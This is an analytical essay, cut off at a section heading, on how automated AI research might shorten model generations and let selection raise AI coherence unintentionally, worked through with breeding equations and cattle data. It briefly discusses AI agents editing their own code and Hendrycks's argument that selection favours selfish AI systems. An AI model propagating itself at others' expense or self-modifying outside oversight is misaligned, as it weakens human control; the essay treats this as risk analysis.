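# How automated AI research could shorten model generations and strengthen selection for coherence

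## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Developers build AI systems in rounds, or *generations*. In each one, a company trains or assembles several candidates, compares them, keeps some, and builds its next systems from those. The new systems sometimes inherit the old ones' weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which hold what a model has learned) and sometimes only their training data, code or recipe. Systems that descend from one another in any of these ways form a *lineage*.

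AI systems now do part of this building themselves. *Automated AI research* is the use of AI systems to propose, code, run and judge the experiments that produce better AI systems. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give the example of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 project in which AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. If more research works this way, generations may become shorter, and the traits that help a system get selected may spread faster.

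*Coherence* may be one of those traits. It is the degree to which a system's choices fit one stable set of preferences across wordings, times and situations. A coherent system consistently pursues the same goals, so whether its coherence is welcome or dangerous depends on whether those goals are good. Selection for coherence is plausibly weak at present. The claim is that automated research could make it strong without anyone deciding that it should.

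### The argument in steps

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research.
2. Research therefore goes faster, and each generation of systems follows the last one sooner.
3. Every generation brings another round of comparing, keeping and discarding, so selection acts more often in a year.
4. Coherence is among the favoured traits: developers, or the AI systems choosing on their behalf, keep coherent candidates more often than incoherent ones.
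5. So coherence rises quickly, and no one has to choose it.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are empirical, and any of them could be false while the others are true. For example, automated research might not shorten generations if every big training run still has to wait for chips. Step 3 also depends on empirical claims, although it looks like arithmetic. A round of selection can change coherence only if the candidates differ in coherence and their successors inherit the difference. *Effective generations per year* counts only the rounds that meet both requirements. If a team compares forty versions of an agent in a month and all forty are equally coherent, the team has had no effective generations for coherence that month.

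Step 5 follows if the rest holds, though "quickly" depends on how much coherence changes in each generation, which can be modeled with the equations that plant and animal breeders use. The words "no one has to choose it" distinguish this argument from the more ordinary prediction that developers will train their models to be consistent because customers like consistency. Here, a developer might pick whichever model does best on a coding test and get a more coherent model as a side effect. Lo and Zhao's mathematical model makes such side effects more plausible. In it, agents that search among more variants of themselves adapt faster toward whatever their evaluator measures, including when the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

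### Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks's use of them

The standard account in evolutionary biology, which goes back to *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), is that selection will change a population as long as three conditions hold: individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (unequal success), and offspring resemble their parents (heredity). Most people who apply evolution to AI start from this account.

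Lewontin stressed how little the recipe assumes. Inheritance can run through genes or through culture. Nobody has to be short of anything, either: two strains of bacteria in a broth with food to spare still undergo selection if one strain divides faster than the other. Any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. (He also complained that biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection above and below the level of the organism, and almost no direct evidence for it. That complaint is worth keeping in mind for AI.)

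Lewontin's 1970 wording required *fitness* to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that this is too strict. If tall members of one generation have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height stops affecting reproductive success after that. The argument about AI therefore requires coherence, but not success, to pass from one system to the next.

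Godfrey-Smith also describes a case in which selection comes entirely from differences in generation length. Individuals of types A and B each split into two copies of themselves, so each leaves two offspring, but A takes one day and B takes two. The As then multiply by 2 every day and the Bs by √2, or about 1.41. Starting from one of each, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days. Similarly, if coherent AI research agents finished building their successors sooner than incoherent ones did, coherence could spread even if no coherent system ever won a head-to-head comparison.

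The recipe describes one cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that the recipe accounts for adaptation only when the cycle repeats, so the number of cycles per year matters a great deal here.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection. They will vary, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt their systems to suit. They will resemble their predecessors, because even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. And people will copy and adopt some of them more than others.

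Hendrycks writes that evolution depends on the number of generations, not the amount of time. In an essay for TIME, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), he notes that scientists have seen meaningful evolutionary change in fast-breeding species such as fruit flies in fewer than ten generations, and says AIs could adapt even faster. A fruit fly grows from egg to adult in about ten days, so ten generations take perhaps four months. An agent that edits its own code could go through ten generations in an afternoon. A company that trains a giant model from scratch each time would take far longer, so whether the comparison holds depends on what counts as a generation.

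Hendrycks's conclusion concerns selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's information at the expense of others, with or without intent. Coherence is a different trait and needs its own evidence. His argument also establishes less than the five steps need. By his account, any resemblance between one version and the next satisfies the heredity condition, but meeting that condition shows only that selection exists. A very faint resemblance would meet it and still let almost nothing accumulate. Hendrycks more or less grants this when he calls the risk a question of degree.

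*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) disputes even the existence claim. It denies that heritable variation is naturally present in modern AI, because many models are monolithic and cannot generate variation. That seems right about a single model, but much less so about many models together. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) reports that the public repository Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026, and that people made most of them by adjusting, imitating or merging a few foundation models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) shows that small language models can reproduce themselves with heritable variation and get better at it under selection. But it calls lineages of large models competing for compute and energy "still far off", and notes that a language model, unlike an organism, can set its mutation rate to zero and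 stop evolving.

### What incoherence costs

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a job candidate in 1955 who is considering three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. But he also prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the first job has more prestige for only slightly less money, so his preferences form a cycle.

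He starts with A. The dean offers to swap it for C in return for $20, and he accepts. He then pays $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and nothing in his preferences would stop him from making the same trades again.

The natural reply is that nobody with foresight would fall for this, and for that version of the story the reply is right. A candidate who knows which offers are coming can see that if he takes B, he'll go on to pay for A. He prefers C to having A and less money, so he stops at C.

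But Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight makes things worse. The candidate holds A, and the dean's first offer is to let him keep A, for a small fee, and end the matter there. If he refuses, he'll get a chance to swap A for B; if he refuses that too, a chance to swap A for C. Now reason backward:

- At the last offer he would take C, since he prefers it to A.
- So the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and he'd take B.
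- So the opening offer is really a choice between B and A-minus-a-fee. If the fee is small enough, he prefers the latter, and he pays.

He has paid for something that three refusals would have left him for free.

Incoherence can cause real losses even when no one is exploiting it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views of everything. One expands into textiles, the next cuts everything outside the core business, and much of the effort is wasted although no one is working against anyone. An AI agent that redesigns a program on Monday, prefers the old design on Tuesday and starts a third on Wednesday wastes effort in the same way.

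Grace concludes that AI systems face some pressure to become coherent, but that it may be so weak that it often doesn't matter. For an agent to reform itself without outside help, roughly four things have to be true: it can detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss is big enough to bother about, the prospect of loss moves it to change, and it can alter its own preferences.

Selection can work without most of the items on that list. It can act against a system that goes in circles and runs out of budget even if the system doesn't notice the problem, mind it, or have the ability to fix it, as long as the system does worse than its rivals in a comparison that decides what comes next. But selection still needs a realistic chance of loss. If no test or customer ever puts a system in a situation where its circular preferences lead to a loss, selection can't act against them.

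Grace credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the point that any history of behaviour is coherent in a trivial sense, because some set of preferences would rank exactly that history above all others. A robot twitching on the floor, for example, could be perfectly maximising twitching. The definition used here therefore requires preferences that stay the same when the wording, the time or the situation changes. A system can fail that test, and researchers can measure how badly.

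### Training as development, choosing as selection

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) argues that the things that evolve are whole trained models and their lineages, which developers copy, modify, keep, imitate or abandon. A single training run also strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, but he calls this "developmental optimisation", roughly the equivalent of an organism growing up.

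The biological boundary isn't perfectly clean. Lewontin remarked that in the broadest sense selection among a body's own cells shapes the body, because some types of cell divide faster than others. So we can reasonably call what happens inside a training run *within-training selection*, as long as we don't confuse it with *between-generation selection*, which determines which finished systems or versions shape their successors. The five steps concern between-generation selection. If every training run produces all of a model's coherence afresh, then doubling the number of generations adds very little, and the argument fails even though the models are coherent.

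Dalla Riva defines a *model-lineage population* as a finite set of lineages that people are using or still developing. Each has frozen weights while it is being evaluated, so its way of telling states of the world apart is fixed during that time. Each can have descendants, which arise when developers continue from a saved copy, fine-tune an existing model (give it some further training), distil it (train a new model to imitate it), or retrain with changes to the architecture, data or objective. The definition applies over a period in which the models' tasks stay roughly the same.

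Such a population meets Lewontin's conditions if descendants inherit substantial structure, if the inherited changes make the lineages differ, and if success in use raises a lineage's chances of becoming a parent. Dalla Riva bred a population of very small language models under similar rules, choosing parents in proportion to their fitness, and found a weak but persistent pressure toward lower error. He thinks the assumptions are more plausible for small laboratory populations and doesn't claim that the commercial market works this way. He says the assumptions would fail if, for example, tasks changed too fast or engineers changed what success means. The heritable trait in his work is the way a model divides up the world, so applying his argument to coherence is a further step.

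His paper does contain a reason for taking that step, however. Training to predict the next word is one environment for a model. The benchmarks, users and managers that decide which lineages survive are another. Some properties barely register in the former and matter a lot in the latter, and among his examples is long-range logical consistency, which is at least a close cousin of coherence. A trait like that is just where between-generation selection could achieve something that next-word prediction does not. (Later stages of training can also bring the second environment inside a run, which eats into the gap.)

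### Four clocks

The length of a generation depends on which systems are reproducing, and at least four processes are going on at once. A developer's *flagship model* is its main new model, as opposed to a small update or a tool built around one. Its training begins with *pretraining*, a long stage in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. *Post-training* then shapes its behaviour with examples, feedback and rewards. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. A *scaffold* is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that let it work as an agent.

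| Clock | One generation | The parent | What the child inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | A newly pretrained main model | The previous flagship, often along with several other older models | Data, code, recipe and text that older models wrote; usually not the weights |
| Post-trained releases | A new release after further training of an existing model | The model whose weights the further training starts from | Weights and much of the recipe |
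| Checkpoints | A saved copy from which training continues or branches | The earlier saved copy | Weights, exactly as they stood at that moment |
| Agents with scaffolds | A revised agent | The version whose code, prompts or memory someone (or the agent itself) edited | The scaffold, and often the very same model inside it |

New generations of flagship models arrive the most slowly, because pretraining takes the longest and costs the most. A scaffold consists of text and code, and an agent can revise its own within minutes. In his paper, Hendrycks raises the possibility of AI evolving through thousands of generations an hour, which makes sense for scaffolds but is far too fast for flagship models.

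Different kinds of development cycle also aren't interchangeable. A thousand rounds of editing prompts and memory might produce an agent that sticks to its plans reliably, but that coherence may be lost if the team discards the scaffold when the next flagship model arrives. Such editing probably also has limits. Dalla Riva proves that no prompt can get a frozen model to distinguish two situations that its weights treat identically in every context, though a tool or a second model in the scaffold might distinguish them.

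Selection at different speeds could even work in opposite directions. Lewontin describes a mould in which mutant particles crowd out the normal ones inside a cell, while moulds with only mutant particles die. Selection among the particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among the moulds favours the normal type. With AI, quick rounds of scaffold editing might favour agents that adapt to whatever the current task seems to reward, while the slower choice between flagship models favours steadier ones, though the reverse is also possible.

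### Why the force may be weak today

The prediction that selection for coherence will go from weak to strong depends on the premise that it is weak now. That premise rests on general considerations, not on a measurement, and could turn out to be false. Hendrycks sets a useful standard for defending it. He says that anyone who thinks natural selection among AIs is negligible must either deny that it happens or argue that adaptation is slow, that there are few different agents, and that there is little competition.

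Flagship models adapt slowly because there haven't been many generations of them. Ten generations are more than enough for fruit flies to adapt, but a developer that replaced its flagship every six months would need five years to get through that many. There are also few distinct lineages, since most of the three million models on Hugging Face descend from a handful of founder models. With so few founders, luck matters a lot. If there are only five serious candidates, a model that is modestly more coherent can easily lose because of an accident of timing or budget.

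Redesign between generations could also weaken selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), a restatement of Lewontin's recipe, adds the requirement that variation be bounded. If children differ wildly from their parents, the next round of changes can erase what one round of selection gained. New flagship models often change architecture, data and post-training all at once. Hendrycks answers that adjacent versions still resemble each other even when the whole field is moving fast. He may well be right about models in general, but coherence could be an exception. A new model could reuse nearly all of its predecessor's code and data, yet its coherence could depend on the one part of post-training that the team rewrote.

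Little competition is the one item on Hendrycks's list that clearly does not hold, because developers compete intensely. But they compete mainly on capability and price, so competition favors coherence only to the extent that more coherent models are also more capable or cheaper.

These reasons to expect weak selection don't carry over neatly to faster development cycles. An agent's scaffold can go through many generations, in many parallel versions, with small edits each time, so the arguments from few generations, few lineages and heavy redesign no longer apply. The point about capability and price remains, but its effect depends on the tests that decide which agents survive. If the tests are short, circular preferences will hardly ever lower an agent's score, and selection for coherence will be close to nil at any speed. If the tests are long projects in which a wavering agent wastes days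 of work, choosing the most capable agent already amounts to choosing a coherent one, so selection for coherence was not weak even before development sped up.

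## How selection adds up over generations

Whether shorter generations matter for coherence depends on how much it changes in each generation. If one round of selection raises average coherence only slightly, the effect of two rounds a year is negligible, but the effect of fifty might not be. Crop and cattle breeders use a short equation to calculate the change in a trait per generation.

### The breeder's equation

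The equation is

R = h²S

*S* is the *selection differential*, the mean of a trait among the candidates a breeder keeps minus its mean among all candidates. *h²* is the trait's *heritability*, the share of a parent's difference from the average that reappears in its offspring. *R*, the response, is the change in the trait's average over one generation. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* credits the equation to the animal breeder Jay Lush.

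Suppose a developer's candidate models average 50 points on a test of coherence, and the developer keeps one that scores 60. Then S is 10. If h² is 0.3, the models built from it should average 53. If h² is zero, they'll average 50 again, even though the model they were built from was more coherent than average.

The yearly response is R/L, where L is the length of a generation in years. Halving L doubles the yearly response if h² and S stay the same, which they often don't. Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, credit Eberhart with adding L to the equation. They think shorter breeding cycles are among the most promising ways for public crop programmes to improve faster without growing much larger.

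### Choosing the best of n

S depends on how much the candidates differ and how picky the breeder is. The usual measure of the differences is the standard deviation, σ. The *selection intensity*, i, measures pickiness as how many standard deviations the kept candidates' average is above the average of all candidates. So S = iσ.

If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve and the developer keeps only the best of n, i is about 0.56 for n = 2, 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that comes very close to these values:

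i ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The logarithm of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 only raises i from 2.51 to about 3.86. (Breeders' tables give a higher figure for the top 1 percent: *Genomic selection and genetic gain for nut yield* uses 2.665 for macadamia seedlings. That is the average for the top hundredth of a very large population, and a batch of only 100 will contain nobody from that top hundredth more than a third of the time.)

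Adding rounds increases total selection much more than adding candidates. If a team can test 100 candidates a year, one round of 100 gives a total selection intensity of 2.51, ten rounds of 10 give 15.4, and fifty rounds of two give 28, more than eleven times as much as the single round.

Developers mostly don't choose on coherence, though. They choose on a coding test, say, and coherence benefits only to the extent that it goes along with the score. If ρ is the correlation between the score and coherence, then

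S = iρσ

The coding test would measure coherence perfectly if the correlation were 1, but at a correlation of 0, S would be zero no matter how many candidates the team compared.

### Two, twelve and fifty generations a year

If a developer keeps the best of ten candidates (i = 1.54) using a score only weakly correlated with coherence (ρ = 0.2), and coherence is modestly heritable (h² = 0.3), the response is 0.3 × 1.54 × 0.2, or about 0.09 standard deviations per generation. These values and the generation rates below are made up for illustration.

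| Generations a year | Yearly gain with ρ = 0.2 | Yearly gain with ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

The gains are measured in standard deviations of coherence among the original candidates. A gain of 0.18 brings the average model to the original 57th percentile, a change hardly anyone would notice. A gain of 1.1 brings it to the 87th percentile. After a gain of 4.6, the average model would be more coherent than all but about one in half a million of the original candidates. The test picks out coherence equally well in every row, and models inherit it equally faithfully, so the gains differ only because the number of rounds does.

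The right-hand column shows the result if the team gets its extra generations by rushing the tests, which lowers ρ from 0.2 to 0.05. Fifty rushed generations then gain about as much as twelve careful ones. The yearly gain is proportional to ρ/L, so it stays the same if generations are four times as fast but the test is a quarter as informative.

Selection for coherence seems especially likely to weaken as generations get shorter, since short tests hardly penalise circular preferences. A team that wants a new generation every week can't wait for the results of a two-week project, so it will tend to drop the longer tests that would have favoured coherent models.

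### What spoils the multiplication

Dairy farmers have tried something like this. Breeders used to judge a bull by the performance of its daughters, which took years. From 2009, French breeders could estimate a bull's value from its DNA while it was still very young. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, compared bulls born before and after the change in three breeds:

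| Breed | Generation interval shortened by a factor of | Rise in yearly genetic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Montbéliarde | 1.7 | 50 percent |
| Normande | 1.9 | 71 percent |
| Holstein | 2.0 | 33 percent |

The fall in L would have raised the yearly gains by 70, 90 and 100 percent if the gain per generation had stayed the same. The yearly gains rose by less than that in every breed, so each generation gained less than before, by about a third in the Holsteins. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of L, because the new method also changed the number of candidates and the accuracy of the evaluations, and the Holsteins had already been improving more than twice as fast as the other breeds.

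Lower accuracy is one plausible reason. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* notes that evaluations of young North American bulls are less accurate than those of bulls with tested daughters. Breeders there accepted the loss because using young bulls let them cut the generation interval for sires from six years to three. They probably gained more than they lost, but they gave up accuracy for speed, as a hurried test does.

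Another reason is that selection can reduce the variation it depends on. When breeders keep only the best animals, the next candidates tend to be more alike. *Optimizing the Construction and Update Strategies for the Genomic Selection*, a study of pig breeding, found that genetic variance shrank with each generation. Among the French Holsteins, the annual increase in inbreeding went from 0.08 to 0.55 percentage points. Doublet and colleagues suspect that breeders relied too heavily on a few elite bulls.

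Even a small decline in σ each generation greatly reduces the total gain. If σ falls by 5 percent per generation in the worked case, fifty generations yield 1.7 standard deviations instead of 4.6, and the total never exceeds 1.85, however many generations follow.

Selection for coherence may not run out of variation. Cobb and colleagues point out that crop breeders have made progress for decades from small founding populations, because many genes each contribute a little to traits like yield and because new mutations replace some of the lost variation. Selection for coherence might last in a similar way if coherence depends on hundreds of small features of the data and training. But coherence might depend mainly on two or three post-training settings, in which case a developer could find the best values in a few rounds and have no useful variation left to select from.

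Luck also matters, especially when few lineages compete. In the worked case, the winner of a round is on average 0.31 standard deviations more coherent than the other candidates. But the score is so weakly related to coherence that almost four winners in ten are less coherent than the average candidate. If each winner is the only parent of the next generation and the spread among candidates stays the same, the lineage has about a one-in-three chance of being less coherent after two generations than it was at the start. That chance falls to about one in seven after twelve generations and about one in seventy after fifty.

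The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of generations, while the scatter due to luck grows only with the square root of that number. So faster generations make selection more reliable as well as quicker, but only if the tests stay good. After fifty generations with the hurried test (ρ = 0.05), the chance that models have become less coherent is still about 29 percent, nearly as high as after two generations with the careful test.

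Finally, selection needs a continuing supply of new variation, and copying alone can destroy variation. Gilestro trained an image-generating network on thirty kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each new network only on the previous one's output. Within fifteen generations only one kind was left, although nobody had selected for it. Mixing in about 10 percent real digits each generation preserved all thirty kinds. The experiment concerns variety in one model's output rather than variety among candidates, but Gilestro cites a similar problem in populations. When developers repeatedly merge models from a fixed pool, the models grow alike and progress stalls. Faster generations would bring that stall sooner in calendar time.

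### Selection and redesign in one equation

The breeder's equation has another weakness as a description of AI development. It treats whatever happens between parent and successor as a fixed fraction, h². Developers rebuild their models deliberately, and the rebuilding can raise or lower coherence on its own account. The *Price equation*, which George Price published in 1970, keeps the two apart:

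Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's score on the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the successors' average score minus the parent's. The left-hand side is the change in the population's average score. The covariance term on the right measures selection, the extent to which parents with higher scores leave more successors. The other term is the average change from parent to successor, weighted by each parent's number of successors. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) says this second term covers everything that isn't selection, including lightning strikes.

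In a hypothetical example, three parent models score 40, 50 and 60 for coherence and have 0, 1 and 2 successors, respectively. Each successor scores 5 points below its parent because of a side effect of the new training recipe.

- *Selection.* The average of w × z is (0 + 50 + 120)/3, or 56.7. Subtracting the average score, 50, leaves a gain of 6.7 (w̄ is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing).
- *Transmission.* The three successors each lose 5 points, so this term is −5.
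- *Total.* The average rises by 1.7. The successors score 45, 55 and 55, which does average 51.7.

Selection for coherence was strong, but the average rose only from 50 to 51.7 because the rebuilding cancelled most of the gain. If the new recipe had lowered each successor's score by 10 points, the successors would have scored 40, 50 and 50, and average coherence would have fallen by 3.3 even though the least coherent model left no successors.

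Redesign can also produce the same result as selection. Suppose each of the three parents leaves exactly one successor, so there is no selection, and an engineer finds a recipe that adds 1.7 points to each successor's coherence score. The average rises by 1.7 points, as before, but because the recipe caused the rise, the rise is not evidence that faster generations were selecting for anything.

More generations a year multiply both the gain from selection and the loss from rebuilding. If each rebuild loses 6.7 points, which cancels the gain, coherence stays the same whether there are two generations a year or two thousand. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay, and notes that the two often act in opposite directions.

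The equation is not specific to living things. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) applies it to chemistry and lists the four things it requires: an ancestor population, a descendant population, the trait value of every member of both, and a record of which descendant came from which ancestor. AI developers could in principle have all four, at least for their own models.

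The second term of the Price equation, transmission, can itself contain selection. Frank explains that one can apply the equation again inside that term, to groups within groups. For example, selection within a training run counts as transmission when the equation is applied to whole models. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives natural selection and the common methods of training neural networks from the same formula. The mathematics therefore can't determine whether training or selection between generations made a population of models coherent, because the answer depends on whether the "parents" in the calculation are whole models or variants inside a run.

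The equation's other limit is that it describes only one step. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that nobody can iterate it from the averages alone, because the next step depends on the full distribution of the trait. In the worked case, the parents' scores ranged from 40 to 60, but the successors' range only from 45 to 55. If the link between score and number of successors is as strong as before, selection adds only 2.2 points in the next round, while rebuilding still lowers the average by 5. The average therefore falls by 2.8 points, whereas multiplying the first step's gain of 1.7 by fifty generations would have predicted a rise.

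Frank reports that critics have compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that you always have to score one more goal than your opponent, which is true but doesn't help anyone win. Frank agrees that the equation is a mathematical identity but thinks it clarifies what selection is. That seems about right for AI. The equation won't predict how coherent models will be in 2030, but it can keep people from attributing an engineer's changes to selection.

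### Coherence itself, or capability with coherence in tow

If the accounts show that coherent models leave more successors, developers might be favouring coherence itself, or they might be favouring capability and getting coherence with it. In 1983, Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a way to tell these apart, which started a "cottage industry" of field studies (Svensson, 2023, *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*).

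Their method is a regression of reproductive success on several traits at once. The slope for each trait, with the other traits held fixed, is its *selection gradient*, β. The selection differential S gives the total effect, including whatever comes from correlated traits. For coherence and capability, both in standard deviations and with a correlation of ρ between them,

S(coherence) = β(coherence) + ρ × β(capability)

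In the worked case, the developer picked the best of ten models on a coding score. If that score is the measure of capability, then β(capability) is 1.54 and β(coherence) is zero, but the differential for coherence is still 0.2 × 1.54, or 0.31. This supports the claim that "no one has to choose it", because coherence can rise generation after generation even if no one prefers coherent models as such.

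*Life history traits and phenotypic selection among sunflower crop–wild hybrids* shows the difference in young sunflowers. Seedlings survived to flowering more often if they emerged early, grew tall early or had long leaves early. When the regression included all three traits, only leaf length had a significant gradient. Selection on leaf length had probably made the other two traits look important.

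The distinction between direct and indirect selection matters for AI because indirect selection for coherence lasts only as long as coherence correlates with capability. If engineers built scaffolds that let a less coherent model finish its projects, capability would stop depending on the model's own coherence. Indirect selection for coherence would then weaken, while any direct preference for coherent models would remain.

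The correlation can also be negative. Between 1964 and 2004, breeders of American Holsteins raised yearly milk yield by 79 percent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that fertility fell almost linearly over the same period, and by the end a cow needed about 30 days longer to conceive. The University of Minnesota had kept an unselected herd in the same conditions since 1964, and neither its yield nor its fertility changed, so better feed or changing farms can't explain these trends. Selection for yield lowered fertility even though nobody wanted less fertile cows. If the most capable AI agents are the ones that reinvent their goals to suit each task, selection for capability would reduce coherence in the same way.

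A correlation between traits among the candidates produces a lasting change only if successors inherit it. Lande's equation for the response to selection, Δz = Gβ, therefore uses the *genetic* covariances (the matrix G), the part of the association between traits that parents pass on. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses the equation to separate a trait's direct response from its response to selection on other traits. Among AI models, capable candidates might be more coherent in one round only because the same team happened to tune both traits. Successors would then inherit the capability but not necessarily the coherence. The worked case avoids this complication by assuming that the score is related to the heritable part of coherence only through coherence itself.

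Gradients separate direct from indirect selection only among the traits that someone has measured, as Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) note. If a larger training budget made models both more coherent and more pleasant to use, and nobody measured pleasantness, the regression could show direct selection for coherence where none existed. A regression also needs many cases, so a developer with thousands of agent variants could estimate a gradient, but one with five flagship candidates couldn't.

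### Where the formulas fit AI badly

All these tools come from the study of organisms, which have at most two parents, don't inherit what their parents learned (culture aside), and vary at random with respect to what would be useful. AI systems can differ from organisms in all three ways.

A new model may have several parents, taking its training data from one older model, its reward signal from another and its code from a third. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* covers the simpler case of two parents, where selecting only one halves the response to selection, to ½h²S. The Price equation allows for more parents, because Frank's version can assign each ancestor a fraction of a descendant. But somebody has to choose the fractions, and it's hard to say what share of a model comes from text its predecessor wrote.

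The method of combining parents matters as well as their number. In one experiment with seven-billion-parameter models, Gilestro made specialists for different kinds of hard puzzle and combined them in two ways. Averaging the weights diluted each specialist's skill, and the result scored 0.41, no better than the best single specialist. Keeping the specialists intact and sending each question to the right one gave a score of 0.50. A trait that only one parent has could therefore fade or survive depending on how engineers combine the parents, and heritability figures from earlier rounds would not reflect that choice.

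Inheritance of acquired changes is probably the bigger departure from biological evolution. Biologists associate the idea with Lamarck and largely rejected it, but a language model can easily inherit what its parent learned through a copy of the parent's weights. Gilestro also ran three lineages of language models for six generations, with each child starting from its parent's added weights and learning one new skill. The children also saw a few examples of the old skills, and accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 0.85 to 0.88. He then introduced selection by replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after every generation. Average accuracy improved sooner, but without merging it finished at 0.804, compared with 0.796 without selection, so nearly all of the improvement came from learning.

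Lo and Zhao, in their November 2026 model, show how large the difference can be. Individuals in their population choose between two actions, and which one pays off depends on a state of the world that everyone shares. The fastest-growing lineage is the one that matches its choices to the odds. At the start the odds switch from 40:60 to 60:40, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is now best. Lo and Zhao count how many generations the population needs to get rid of 99 percent of its loss in growth rate:

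- With *Darwinian* adaptation, behaviour is fixed and only the shares of the two lineages change. This takes about 145 generations.
- With *Lamarckian* adaptation, the badly adapted lineage also closes a tenth of its remaining gap in each generation and passes on the improvement. This takes about 22.
- With *agent-directed* adaptation, that lineage also tries out a variant of itself in each generation, which closes a random share of the gap, up to half, before the learning step. This takes 6.2 generations, or 3.9 if it tries ten variants and keeps the best.

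Much of the Darwinian delay comes from waiting for a rare behaviour to become common, which learners don't have to do. By the model's formula, making the well-adapted lineage ten times rarer adds roughly 28 generations. The model has no mutation, so if nobody has the right behaviour to begin with, selection alone never produces it.

The ranking depends on the assumptions. Lamarckian adaptation has the higher long-run rate only if learning closes more than a certain share of the gap per generation. In this example the threshold is 7.8 percent, so a rate of 10 percent is only slightly above it. Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant moves in the right direction and differs only in how far it goes, whereas real research agents propose many changes that make things worse.

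In this model, as the learners catch up, the two lineages behave more alike, the better one loses its advantage, and selection between them weakens. If coherence follows the same pattern, automated research could quickly make AI systems much more coherent, as predicted, while selection for coherence weakened because every candidate had already learned it. Stronger selection would then not explain the increase in coherence.

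What the learners learn would also matter. An evaluator might reward an agent for giving the same answer to reworded questions, which is easier to check than whether it pursues stable goals over a month. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection on real outcomes eventually corrects a population whose learners follow a mistaken evaluator, though very slowly if the wrong target is close to the right one. The correction happens when a lineage that always had the right behaviour and never followed the evaluator takes over. No such lineage exists if they all learn from the same evaluator.

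## How far automated research shortens the time between models

The rates of two, twelve and fifty generations a year are hypothetical and show how gains add up. The real rate should be easiest to find for flagship models, because companies announce them, but counting announcements doesn't give the number of generations.

AI companies announce new models quickly. On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Both companies released newer models within four weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the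 Intelligence Index* (2026).

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* names Opus 4.5 as the company's best model of November 2025 and gives test results for four later models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. That is at least four new models in about seven months. If each were a new generation, Anthropic would be producing about seven generations a year.

Most of these releases probably weren't new flagship generations. A company with a good pretrained base will post-train it several times and give each result its own name. Even a release as important as ChatGPT didn't need a new base. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that OpenAI made it by modifying GPT-3.5, a model it already had. Five releases from one base count as five post-trained generations but only one flagship generation. Anthropic also sells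 models in several sizes, so a Sonnet that comes out a few weeks after an Opus may be its sibling rather than its descendant.

A count of releases can also miss generations, because a company could build a model, use it to develop the next one and retire it without releasing it. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the public could, and a model can start helping to build its successors as soon as the staff have it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's reminder that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.)

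### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

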